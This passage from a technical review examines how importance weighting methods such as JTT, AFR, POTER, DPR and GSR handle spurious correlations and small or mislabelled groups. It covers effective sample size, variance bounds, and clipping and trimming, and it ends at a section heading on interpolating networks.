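The tuned factor is several times too large on three datasets and slightly too small on the fourth. Part of the confusion may come from differing descriptions of JTT. Qiu and colleagues write its loss with separate averages over the errors and the other examples, which would be inverse-frequency weighting with a factor of one. The original algorithm instead repeats each error λ times.

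The pseudo-groups also may not match the true groups. On CivilComments, JTT's error set contains about 96% of the toxic comments and at most 1% of the non-toxic ones, whichever identity they mention. The first model must have classified nearly every comment as non-toxic, so JTT is close to label balancing on this dataset. Label balancing may well be enough here, since Liu and colleagues mention that it does about as well as Group DRO on its own.

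AFR's weights are further from inverse group propensities, since two images of waterbirds on land can have very different weights. They would be true inverse propensities only if an image's chance of entering the dataset depended on how confidently a model trained later would classify it, and nobody has suggested why it would.

### Zhou and Zhu's experiments

Zhou and Zhu combine their weights with two other components. One discourages correlations among the network's final features. The other, causal feature selection, removes features one at a time and rewards the model for relying on those necessary for its correct predictions. They tested the combination, CCR, on CivilComments, MultiNLI and two smaller sets of reviews with artificial shortcuts. In the Yelp set, most low-rated reviews imitate Hemingway's style and most high-rated ones imitate Shakespeare's. In the beer set, the shortcut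 is whether an added comment concerns the beer's appearance or its aroma. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| JTT | 69.3% | 72.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| AFR | 68.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| CCR | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |

CCR came first on all four datasets, beating the better of JTT and AFR by 1.0 to 2.9 points, but Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once.

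To see how much the weights contributed, they removed or replaced components on the Yelp data:

| Components | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 85.0% |
| Propensity weights alone | 85.7% |
| Uncorrelated features alone | 86.6% |
| Uncorrelated features and causal selection | 87.0% |
| All three, with Zhou and Zhu's weights | 88.7% |
| All three, with AFR's weights | 89.2% |
| All three, with JTT's weights | 88.3% |

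The weights added 0.7 points on their own and 1.7 points when combined with the other two components. AFR's and JTT's weights did about as well as those meant to follow from the derivation. The reported percentages are consistent with a worst group of roughly 235 test reviews, so the last three rows differ by only one or two reviews. This experiment gives no reason to prefer weights derived from a propensity argument over tuned weights.

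### When the guessed groups are wrong

Suppose 1,000 training examples share a label, with 950 in the majority group and 50 in the minority. The first model misclassifies 19 majority examples and 30 minority examples. Error is then a good clue to group membership, because the minority makes up 5% of the examples but 61% of the errors. Inverse-frequency weights give half the total weight to the 49 errors and half to the other 951 examples.

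| Examples | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct | 931 | 0.05% | 48.9% |
| Majority, misclassified | 19 | 1.02% | 19.4% |
| Minority, correct | 20 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Minority, misclassified | 30 | 1.02% | 30.6% |

The minority gets about 32% of the weight instead of the intended 50%, and 97% of that weight falls on the 30 members that were hardest for the first model.

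A larger factor can balance the two groups' weights. In this example, weighting each error 83 times as heavily as a correct example, instead of 19 times, would give each group half the total weight. This may be why JTT's tuned factors tend to exceed the inverse frequencies.

But the estimate of risk would still be wrong. The first model errs on 2% of the majority and 60% of the minority, so its error on balanced groups is 31%. With the factor of 83, its weighted error is 81%, because its own mistakes carry most of the weight in both groups. In general, the weighted average loss in a group is

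$$\frac{\sum_{i \in g} w_i \ell_i}{\sum_{i \in g} w_i} = \bar\ell_g + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, \ell)}{\bar w_g},$$

where ℓ̄_g and w̄_g are the group's plain averages and Cov_g is the covariance of weight and loss within the group. When everyone in a group has the same weight, the covariance is zero. Weights based on errors are higher for hard examples, and a second model will probably find many of the same examples hard, so the estimate of its risk will be too high as well.

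The effect on training seems milder. Liu and colleagues replaced every example in JTT's Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same true group. This kept the group shares but removed the preference for hard examples. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. At least on this dataset, JTT works mainly by changing the group shares.

The makeup of its error set on Waterbirds, again worked out from the published figures, shows how it changes them:

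| Group | Images in *E* | Training share | Weighted share, factor 18 | Weighted share, factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 73.0% | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 68 | 3.8% | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 1.2% | 9.7% | 16.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 22.0% | 36.8% | 48.0% |

In the training data, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are about 359 times as high on a water background as on a land background. The inverse-frequency factor reduces this ratio to 10, and the tuned factor reduces it to 1.7. JTT therefore removes most of the shortcut, though its implied target is 64% waterbirds, which is an unlikely proportion to choose in advance.

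More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the shortcut holds. When Liu and colleagues removed these apparent false alarms from the set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. With the same factor of 100, landbirds would then outnumber waterbirds 6.5 to 1 on water backgrounds, so the weights would create the opposite shortcut.

On CelebA, no factor works well. Qiu and colleagues trained AFR's last layer on data with 14 blond women for every blond man. At the test accuracies Liu and colleagues report for ERM, it would misclassify 53 of every 100 blond men and about 153 of every 1,400 blond women, so women would also make up nearly three quarters of the errors on blond people. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find weights that balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the labels, but it failed. With weights from the true groups,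 the same retraining reached 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with AFR's 82%.

### Mislabelled examples

Suppose a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird. A first model that has learned the task, or only the background, will predict "landbird". The method will count this as an error and raise the example's weight, a problem shared by any rule that gives more weight to high-loss examples.

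On Waterbirds, a little label noise is enough to fill the smallest group mostly with mislabeled examples. If 10% of the labels flip at random, about 350 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird", while only about 50 of the real waterbirds on land keep that label. Recorded attributes do not help, because the mislabeled landbirds fall into the same group as the real waterbirds on land and outnumber them 7 to 1.

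In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by comparing Group DRO and AFR with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using similar examples before retraining the last layer, and with their own method, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | No added noise | 10% of labels flipped | 20% | 30% |
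|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

POTER weights training images by comparing them with a reference set instead of using a first model's errors. The reference set consists of validation images with known groups, and the rare groups get most of the weight. POTER then uses optimal transport to match the training images to the reference set with the smallest total distance between image features. Only images with the same label can be matched. Each training image gets a score *f_i*, which measures how much the total distance would rise if that image counted for more. Its weight is proportional to exp(−*f_i*/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the reference waterbirds on land,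 so it gets a high score and little weight.

POTER's average weights for the four Waterbirds groups, in the usual order, are 0.31, 6.32, 10.19 and 1.87. The inverse propensities for equal groups are 0.34, 6.51, 21.41 and 1.13, so POTER's weights are close for landbirds but about half the inverse propensity for the rarest group. They also vary a great deal within groups, so they do not make the loss an unbiased estimate either. POTER is robust, but it needs clean labels and known groups in the validation set to compute the weights, whereas AFR needs them only for tuning.

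### Looking for better clues

Other recent methods also use pseudo-groups but infer them from different evidence. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) trains the first model fully, then blurs each training image and flags those whose predictions change. The method assumes that the network has memorised the exceptions to its shortcut individually, and that memorised predictions change easily when the image is altered. On Waterbirds, blurring flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. In a single run, sampling the resulting pseudo-groups equally raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups.

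Judging by the group shares, false alarms seem to matter more than missed minority examples. Kumar argues the reverse, on the grounds that counting an ordinary image more often does little harm. But 293 of the 462 flagged images belong to the majority groups, and their extra weight leaves the two minority groups with 22% of the total instead of 50%. Removing these false alarms would raise the minority share to 51%, while catching every minority image would raise it only to about 26%.

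*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits each class into two pseudo-groups using the network's features. An example goes into the minority pseudo-group if its features lie closer to the average of another class than to that of its own. In a toy model with two classes, the paper proves that this recovers the true groups exactly if the spurious feature is strong enough. When the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, the spurious feature has to be about 1.05 times as strong as the real signal. Averaging the two pseudo-groups with equal weight then gives an unbiased estimate of the class's average features, so the propensity argument holds here. The method uses that average to transform the features, then trains a new classifier on them.

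Losses early in training depend on a similar condition. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, if the spurious feature is strong enough, the attribute alone initially determines whether an example's expected loss is above or below that of a coin flip. When the attribute matches the label in 95% of examples, the spurious feature must be about 1.1 times as strong as the real one. An early loss can therefore reveal an example's group, but it is a poor measure of how hard the bird itself is to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi score difficulty from the spurious feature and difficulty from the real one separately, and use the scores to select examples. On Waterbirds, ERM trained on the selected 10% of the data had a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than ordinary ERM.

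Neither proof applies if the shortcut is weaker than the real signal. The first model may then make mistakes for reasons other than the shortcut, and its errors would be a poor guide to group membership.

### Choosing a target, or avoiding groups

DPR does start from a stated target. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, divide the data into examples that follow the shortcut and examples that conflict with it, and aim to minimise the larger of the two average losses. They assume that the conflicting examples always have the higher loss. The objective then reduces to

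$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(\text{conflict} \mid x_i)}{p(\text{conflict})}\, \ell_i,$$

which is an importance-weighted loss for a target made up entirely of conflicting examples.

This target is bad if taken literally. On Waterbirds, it would contain only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background would again perfectly predict the label, but in the opposite direction. A model that learned this reversed shortcut would also violate the assumption behind the objective.

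In practice, the weights are less extreme. Han and colleagues train a deliberately biased model and sample each example in proportion to one minus the probability that this model gives to the correct label. Suppose that probability is 95% for a typical matching Waterbirds image and 10% for a typical mismatched one. Matching and mismatched images would have nearly equal total weight. If the probability for matching images were 99% instead, the mismatched ones would have 83% of the total weight. The actual target balance therefore depends on how confident the biased model is, and Han and colleagues include a setting to adjust this.

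DPR still performs well. In one test, models had to tell young faces from old ones, and only 0.5% of the training faces broke the link between age and gender. On test faces that all broke this link, DPR reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for ERM and 56.1% for JTT. On a balanced test set, it reached 87.6%, compared with 77.8% for ERM and 77.9% for JTT. DPR also uses altered copies of the training images, so the improvement may not come entirely from the weights.

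*Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025) does not use pseudo-groups. It chooses weights that make the features of each class match those of the whole dataset in mean and covariance, while keeping the classes balanced. If the features described only the background, this would make background and label close to independent, as the balanced targets do. If the features also described the bird, matching them would hide the difference between the classes, so Zhao and colleagues take the features from a network trained to rely on the shortcut.

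The attribute labels used for tuning are harder to do without. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) try to replace them with guesses based on a model's predictions. They retrain the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class. To choose how many, they use an ERM model's predictions to split each class of the validation data into two parts, and keep the setting with the best accuracy on the part where the model does worst. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority's share differed between the two parts of a class by 28.7 percentage points on average. This split is far from a clean separation of the groups, but they found it was enough to pick settings with near-optimal worst-group accuracy.

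## Small groups, missing groups and the variance of large weights

Even with every attribute recorded correctly, Waterbirds would still contain only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Equal-groups weighting gives these images a quarter of the total weight. If they happen to include too many pelicans that are easy to classify, or too many birds half hidden by bamboo, the weighting also magnifies that sampling error.

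### What 4,795 weighted images are worth

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this cost in 1965. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

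With equal weights, this is simply *n*. If one example has almost all the weight, it is close to 1, because the others hardly affect the average. For weights based on counted group shares, the formula reduces to

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_g q(g)^2 / n_g},$$

and for equal groups on Waterbirds it gives

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{16}{\frac{1}{3498} + \frac{1}{184} + \frac{1}{56} + \frac{1}{1057}} \approx 652.$$

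The 4,795 images therefore have an effective sample size of about 650. The term for the 56 waterbirds on land makes up 73% of the denominator, so the other groups have little influence on the result. Adding unlimited landbirds on land would raise the effective sample size only to 660, while adding 56 more waterbirds on land would raise it to 1,026.

A large weight does little harm if many examples share it. On CelebA, equal-groups weights reduce the effective sample size to about 12% of the full sample, slightly less than the 14% on Waterbirds, but that is still about 20,000 portraits, which is plenty for most purposes.

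The choice of target also affects the effective sample size. On Waterbirds, it is 912 for the equal-attributes target and 1,192 for the independence target. All three targets remove the correlation between bird type and background, but the equal-groups target also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. This increase makes the effective sample size more than a quarter smaller than under the equal-attributes target, which keeps the share at 23%.

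Kish's formula can overstate the effective sample size. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weights, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. A classifier that relies on the background violates this assumption, because its error rate is highest in the groups with the largest weights. For the example classifier with the 16.5% balanced error, 652 equally weighted images would give a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 1.8 points, about what 420 equally weighted images would give.

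### The second moment of the weights

The same quantity appears in learning theory. As a sample grows, the ratio of its effective size to its actual size approaches (E[*w*])²/E[*w*²], as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves for one family of survey weights. Importance weights average one, so the effective sample size is roughly *n*/E[*w*²]. On Waterbirds, the second moment E[*w*²] is 7.3, the same factor by which weighting increased the squared gradient compared with sampling.

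Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the second moment measures how far the target distribution is from the training distribution. (It is an exponential of their Rényi divergence of order two.) They then use it to bound the error of the weighted estimate. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_q \;\le\; \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M \log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

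where *M* is the largest weight. Since *n*/E[*w*²] is the effective sample size, the last term is what an unweighted sample of that size would give. The largest weight appears only in the middle term, which shrinks faster as *n* grows.

At 95% confidence, the bound allows the true balanced error on Waterbirds to exceed the estimate by up to 10.5 percentage points for a single model and 20.4 points for the best of a thousand models. Without weights, the single-model figure would be 3.6 points. The weighted figures are still pessimistic, but they are far below the 38 and 64 points that the bound of Schnabel and colleagues allows, because that bound does not use the variance of the weighted losses.

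Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for some model in the class, the estimate can be off by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1}{4n}},$$

or 1.8 points on Waterbirds. They guarantee this only with a probability of about 0.1%, so it says little about typical errors. The proof also relies on a model that is wrong on every example, whose weighted loss is just the average weight. With counted shares that average is exactly one, so the argument does not carry over to them.

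When the second moment is infinite, weighting can fail completely. In one of their simulations, the training points had 0.3 times the standard deviation of the target points, so a few training points far from the centre had enormous weights. The weighted classifier's error was close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, which makes the second moment finite, learning succeeded fairly quickly. Weights for a fixed set of groups are always finite if positivity holds, but their second moment grows without limit as a group's training share approaches zero.

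### Why the unbiased weights are rarely the best

A smaller weight on the rare group would make the trained model less sensitive to which examples happened to be sampled, but the training objective would differ slightly from the intended one. *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best compromise between these effects for a linear regression with two groups.

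In their model, the outcome is

$$y = a_g + x^\top \beta + \varepsilon.$$

The groups have the same slopes β but different intercepts, *a*₁ and *a*₀. The *d* features are independent of the group, and the noise ε has variance σ². Group 1 makes up a share *p*_tr of the training data and *p*_te of the target. Group membership is not an input to the regression, so it must fit a single intercept to everyone.

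Let *p* be group 1's share of the weighted data, so that its members have weight *p*/*p*_tr and the others (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*_tr). The unbiased choice is *p* = *p*_te, and *p* = *p*_tr means no weighting. For large *n*, the expected squared error on the target is approximately σ² plus two terms:

$$\text{bias}^2 = \left[p_{te}(1-p)^2 + (1-p_{te})\,p^2\right](a_1 - a_0)^2,$$

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2 \left[\frac{p^2}{p_{tr}} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p_{tr}}\right] \frac{d+1}{n}.$$

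The bracketed expression in the variance term is the second moment of the weights, so the variance is the noise times the number of parameters, divided by the effective sample size.

Differentiating both terms with respect to *p* and setting the sum to zero gives

$$2(a_1 - a_0)^2 (p - p_{te}) + \frac{2\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}(p - p_{tr}) = 0.$$

The first part pulls *p* towards the target share and the second towards the training share. The solution is

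$$p^* = \frac{p_{te} + \eta\, p_{tr}}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1 - a_0)^2\, p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}.$$

Suppose the target is balanced, so *p*_te = 0.5, but group 1 makes up 5% of the training data. The model has 50 parameters, σ² = 1 and the intercept gap is 1. With 1,000 examples, η is 1.05 and *p*\* is about 0.27. Increasing the sample to 10,000 examples lowers η to 0.105 and raises *p*\* to about 0.46.

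| Examples | Group 1's weighted share | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 (no weighting) | 0.453 | 0.050 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 (best) | 0.303 | 0.101 | 0.404 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 (unbiased) | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.513 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 (no weighting) | 0.453 | 0.005 | 0.458 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 (best) | 0.252 | 0.022 | 0.274 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 (unbiased) | 0.250 | 0.026 | 0.276 |

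With 1,000 examples, the unbiased weights do slightly worse than no weights, and the compromise does clearly better than both. With 10,000, the unbiased weights are almost as good as the best ones. In a finite sample, the best weights equal the unbiased ones only in special cases, such as when the training and target shares match, but the difference is often too small to matter.

When group 1 is rare, *n p*_tr(1 − *p*_tr) is close to the number of group 1 examples. With unit noise and a unit gap between the groups, η is then roughly the number of parameters per rare example. If there is one parameter per rare example, *p*\* lies about halfway between the training share and the target share. A smaller gap also raises η, since there is less bias to correct.

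The formula explains the trade-off well, but I wouldn't use it to set the weights of a neural network. It is a large-sample approximation, and 50 rare examples for 50 parameters is already a small sample for it. The features in this model also carry no information about the group, so the regression has no shortcut to learn. On Waterbirds, giving the rare groups too little weight does further harm because it leaves the background useful for predicting the bird.

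*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of losses. It bounds the excess risk for two groups by

$$A\,(p - p_{te})^2 + \frac{B}{\text{ESS}},$$

where *A* and *B* are constants and the effective sample size depends on the weighted share *p*. The *p* that minimises the bound again lies between the training share and the target share. It need not minimise the risk itself, since this is only an upper bound.

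### Learning the group weights

The constants in these formulas are unknown for a real network, so Holstege and colleagues search for good weights with a two-level procedure. It retrains only the last layer of a network and sets aside part of the data as a validation set. Each round goes as follows:

1. Train the last layer on the training part with the current group weights.
2. Compute the loss on the validation part, using the unbiased weights *q(g)/p(g)*.
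3. Calculate how this loss would change if each group's training weight changed slightly and the last layer were retrained.
4. Raise the weights that would lower the loss, reduce the others, and rescale them all to sum to one.

After the last round, the procedure returns the weights with the lowest validation loss. It still uses inverse propensity weights to measure how well the model does on the target, but it can train the model with different weights.

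Step 3 can be done without retraining. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters, and the implicit function theorem gives the rate at which the parameters must move to keep it at zero as a weight changes. Computing this rate requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is manageable for a last layer but takes a lot of computation for a whole network.

Holstege and colleagues applied the procedure to five methods on three datasets, with five runs each. They chose weights to improve the average of the group accuracies for the first three methods in the table, and worst-group accuracy for Group DRO and JTT, changing the validation loss in step 2 to match. The table gives the change in the targeted measure, in percentage points.

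| Method | Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weighting | Average over groups | +1.13 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Subsampling | Average over groups | +0.82 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Retraining on balanced subsets | Average over groups | +0.41 | −0.02 | +0.37 |
| Group DRO | Worst group | +4.18 | +4.33 | +0.70 |
| JTT | Worst group | +5.61 | −3.67 | +3.80 |

Of the 15 changes, 12 were statistically significant improvements at the 10% level, 8 of them also at the 5% level. If the learned weights made no difference, we would expect one or two significant results by chance. The comparison may also favour the standard weights, because Holstege and colleagues tuned the other settings for the standard weights and reused those settings for the learned ones.

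The clear exception is JTT on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.6%. The learned weights did not help on the validation set either, so the search itself had failed. JTT's usual method of trying a range of values for one factor gave better weights than this less constrained search.

The large gains are all in the last two rows, where the standard methods did not use unbiased weights for a stated target. The first three rows test the bias-variance argument more directly, and their gains are at most 1.13 points. Learned weights still raised worst-group accuracy over ordinary group weighting by 2.9 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 4.0 on MultiNLI, although the procedure did not optimize for it. With subsampling on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.3 points while average accuracy hardly changed.

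The theory predicts larger gains for smaller datasets. Holstege and colleagues tested this by repeating the group-weighting experiment on fractions of CelebA. The benefit peaked at around 10% of the data, which would leave about 139 blond men for training. It shrank at 5%, and they suspect the validation set had become too small. That set would have contained only about eight blond men if it had the same group shares as the training set.

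A small group therefore limits this procedure too. But the procedure uses the validation images to fit only a handful of group weights instead of a whole classifier, which makes overfitting less likely.

### Learning a weight for every example

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSR, a method that learns a separate weight for each example. GSR first trains a network with ERM on most of the training data, for example 90%. It then retrains the last layer on the rest, choosing the example weights to reduce the worst-group loss on a third set, the target set.

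To update the weights, GSR uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The effect of example *i*'s weight on the target set's loss is

$$\frac{d R_{\text{target}}}{d w_i} = -\nabla R_{\text{target}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where θ̂ is the trained last layer and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of its weighted training loss. If the result is negative, more weight on the example would lower the target loss, so GSR raises the weight. It computes these effects for each group in the target set and combines them with an update like that of Group DRO.

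The matrix *H* accounts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.5%.

GSR needs no attribute labels for the training data, but it does need them for the usual validation set. Qiao and colleagues split that set in half, using one half as the target set and the other to select the final model. Using the same examples for both led to overfitting. They report these worst-group accuracies:

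| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Equal group sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Retraining on balanced subsets | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

GSR beats retraining on balanced subsets, which uses the same number of attribute labels, by one point on average. The advantage comes entirely from the two text datasets. The standard Waterbirds validation set is balanced, unlike the training set, so it contains many more examples from the rare groups than a random sample of the same size would. Practitioners whose validation data resemble their training data could expect less from either method. GSR also has lower mean accuracy than ordinary training.

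The learned weights do not resemble inverse propensities. They upweight the rare groups and downweight landbirds on land, but the groups' total weights remain unequal, and weights vary widely within each group. The weighted loss therefore no longer estimates the risk under any particular mix of the groups.

This freedom helps when labels are wrong. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the data used for retraining, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. GSR gave almost all the mislabelled examples from rare groups weights near zero, whereas weighting by inverse group share would have given them the same large weight as the correctly labelled ones. Like POTER, GSR relies on a separate set with clean labels to distinguish mislabelled examples from correct ones.

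### Empty and nearly empty groups

None of these methods can learn from a group with no examples, because such a group adds nothing to the weighted loss whatever its weight. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes the extreme case as a perfect spurious correlation, in which some combinations of label and attribute are absent from the training data.

*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a guide for medical statisticians, describes two ways positivity can fail. A random violation happens by chance in a particular sample. For example, a random sample of 200 images from the Waterbirds training distribution would include no waterbirds on land about one time in ten. A structural violation would persist in any sample. If a hospital uses its portable scanner only for patients who already have a pneumonia diagnosis, its archive will never contain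 a healthy patient's scan from that machine.

The group count is zero in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the data arose. More data of the same kind would eventually include examples from the missing group in the first case, but not in the second. There, the hospital would have to scan some healthy patients on the portable machine, or assume that what the model learned from other scanners carries over.

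A nearly empty group is more misleading than a missing one because the weighting formula still returns a number. For *G* groups with equal target shares, the effective sample size is always less than *G*² times the size of the smallest group. With four groups and only one image of a waterbird on land, the effective sample size stays below 16 even if the other groups contain millions of images. Whether the classifier gets that one image right also changes the estimated balanced error by 25 percentage points.

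The example classifier errs on 40% of waterbirds on land, so with five such images it would get all five right about 8% of the time. The estimate would then be about 10 points too low. A standard error computed from the same five images would not reveal the problem, since it would be zero when all five answers are correct.

### Clipping, trimming and softer weights

Practitioners often avoid very large weights by changing the weighting rule, which also changes the quantity that the weighted loss estimates. For the equal-groups target on Waterbirds, the main options are:

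- **Clipping**, or truncation, sets a ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, waterbirds on land have a weight of 10 instead of 21.4, and the other weights stay the same.
- **Trimming** discards every example whose weight would exceed a threshold.
- **Softened weights** raise the ratio *q(g)/p(g)* to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of one half gives square-root weights, for which there is also a separate argument based on the early phase of network training.
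- **Relative weights** divide *q(g)* by a mixture of the two shares, (1 − λ)*p(g)* + λ*q(g)*, so no weight can exceed 1/λ.

Kimura and Hino explain that the last two accept some bias in exchange for stability, and that relative weights are also easier to compute reliably because they avoid dividing by a tiny training share. Each rule implies its own mix of groups. The fourth column of the table shows the odds of a waterbird on a water background divided by the odds on a land background. A value of 1 means the background carries no information about the bird.

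| Weights | Waterbirds on land, weighted share | Effective sample size | Odds ratio | Example error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 4,795 | 359 | 3.1% |
| Square-root | 6.6% | 3,176 | 18.9 | 7.0% |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 10.9% | 1,689 | 5.0 | 10.6% |
| Clipped at 10 | 13.5% | 1,138 | 2.1 | 12.9% |
| Equal groups | 25.0% | 652 | 1 | 16.5% |
| Trimmed above 10 | 0% | 1,350 | Infinite | 8.7% |

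In the first five rows, the remaining shortcut is stronger when the effective sample is larger. Square-root weights give an effective sample two thirds the size of the original, but on land backgrounds landbirds still have 7.9 times the total weight of waterbirds.

Liu, Wang and colleagues stress the difference between clipping and trimming. Clipping keeps the original target and introduces bias to reduce variance, whereas trimming changes the target to the examples that remain.

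Clipping the weights at 10 makes the estimate of the example classifier's balanced error less accurate, because it reduces the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.2 points but introduces a bias of 3.6 points. Clipping might still help in training, for the reasons Holstege and colleagues give. Cortes and colleagues tried it in the simulation with the 0.75 ratio. Performance did not change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then it got worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors, and group weights computed from counts are usually correct.

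They had more success with averaging. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into bins and gave each example its bin's average weight. A single bin is equivalent to no weighting, while one bin per example keeps the exact weights. When they chose the number of bins by cross-validation, the model needed less data to reach a low error than it did with the exact weights. Similarly averaging the weights across the two mismatched groups of Waterbirds, and across the two matching groups, gives about 10 and 0.53, almost exactly the weights for the equal-attributes target.

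Trimming is the least suitable way to control large weights when the data contain a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, it discards the images of waterbirds on land, so every remaining image with a land background shows a landbird. A medical researcher can reasonably restrict a study to patients who might have received either treatment, but a bird classifier will still encounter waterbirds on land even if they were dropped from its training set.

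The standard trimming thresholds from medicine do not work here either. On Waterbirds, with the background as the treatment, the propensity score is 95% for landbirds and 5% for waterbirds. Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate trimming with a rule that keeps only scores between 10% and 90%, which would discard every Waterbirds image.

Overlap weights avoid thresholds. If *e* is the propensity score, each treated person gets weight 1 − *e* and each untreated person gets weight *e*. No weight can exceed one, and people with scores near 0 or 1 count for little in the comparison. The target population is weighted in proportion to *e*(1 − *e*), which is largest at *e* = 0.5, so it consists mostly of people who could realistically have received either treatment. Within this family of weights, overlap weights give the treatment effect estimate with the smallest variance in large samples.

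On Waterbirds, *e*(1 − *e*) is almost the same for both types of bird, so overlap weights reproduce the equal-attributes target. On CelebA, *e*(1 − *e*) is much smaller for blond people, because about 6% of them are men, compared with 48% of the others. Overlap weights still make attribute and label independent there, and they raise the effective sample size from about 105,000 under equal attributes to 144,000. But they also reduce blond people from 15% of the data to 3.6%, even though the task is to recognise blond hair.

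If a group is empty, overlap weights remove the whole class it belongs to. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, every waterbird would have a propensity score of zero, and the 1,057 waterbirds on water would each get a weight of zero. The weighted training set would then contain only landbirds, and a classifier could fit it perfectly by always predicting "landbird".

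## Weighted losses in networks that fit every training example

The choice of weights matters only if it changes the trained model, and in a network that fits every training example it may not. Suppose some parameters θ\* give a loss of zero on every example. Then for any positive weights,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta^*; x_i, y_i) = 0,$$

and a weighted sum of non-negative losses can't be lower than that. Equal weights, inverse propensities and weights picked at random all have the same minimisers. Researchers call this state, in which a model fits every training example, interpolation. Large networks reach it easily.

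The weighted loss is still an unbiased estimate of the target risk for any model fixed in advance. But many models reach zero training loss, some by using the bird and others by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Which one training produces depends on the initial parameters and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts them.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace this warning to Shimodaira (2000), who noted that weights can be useless when the model can represent the true relation between input and label.

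### Weights that fade during training

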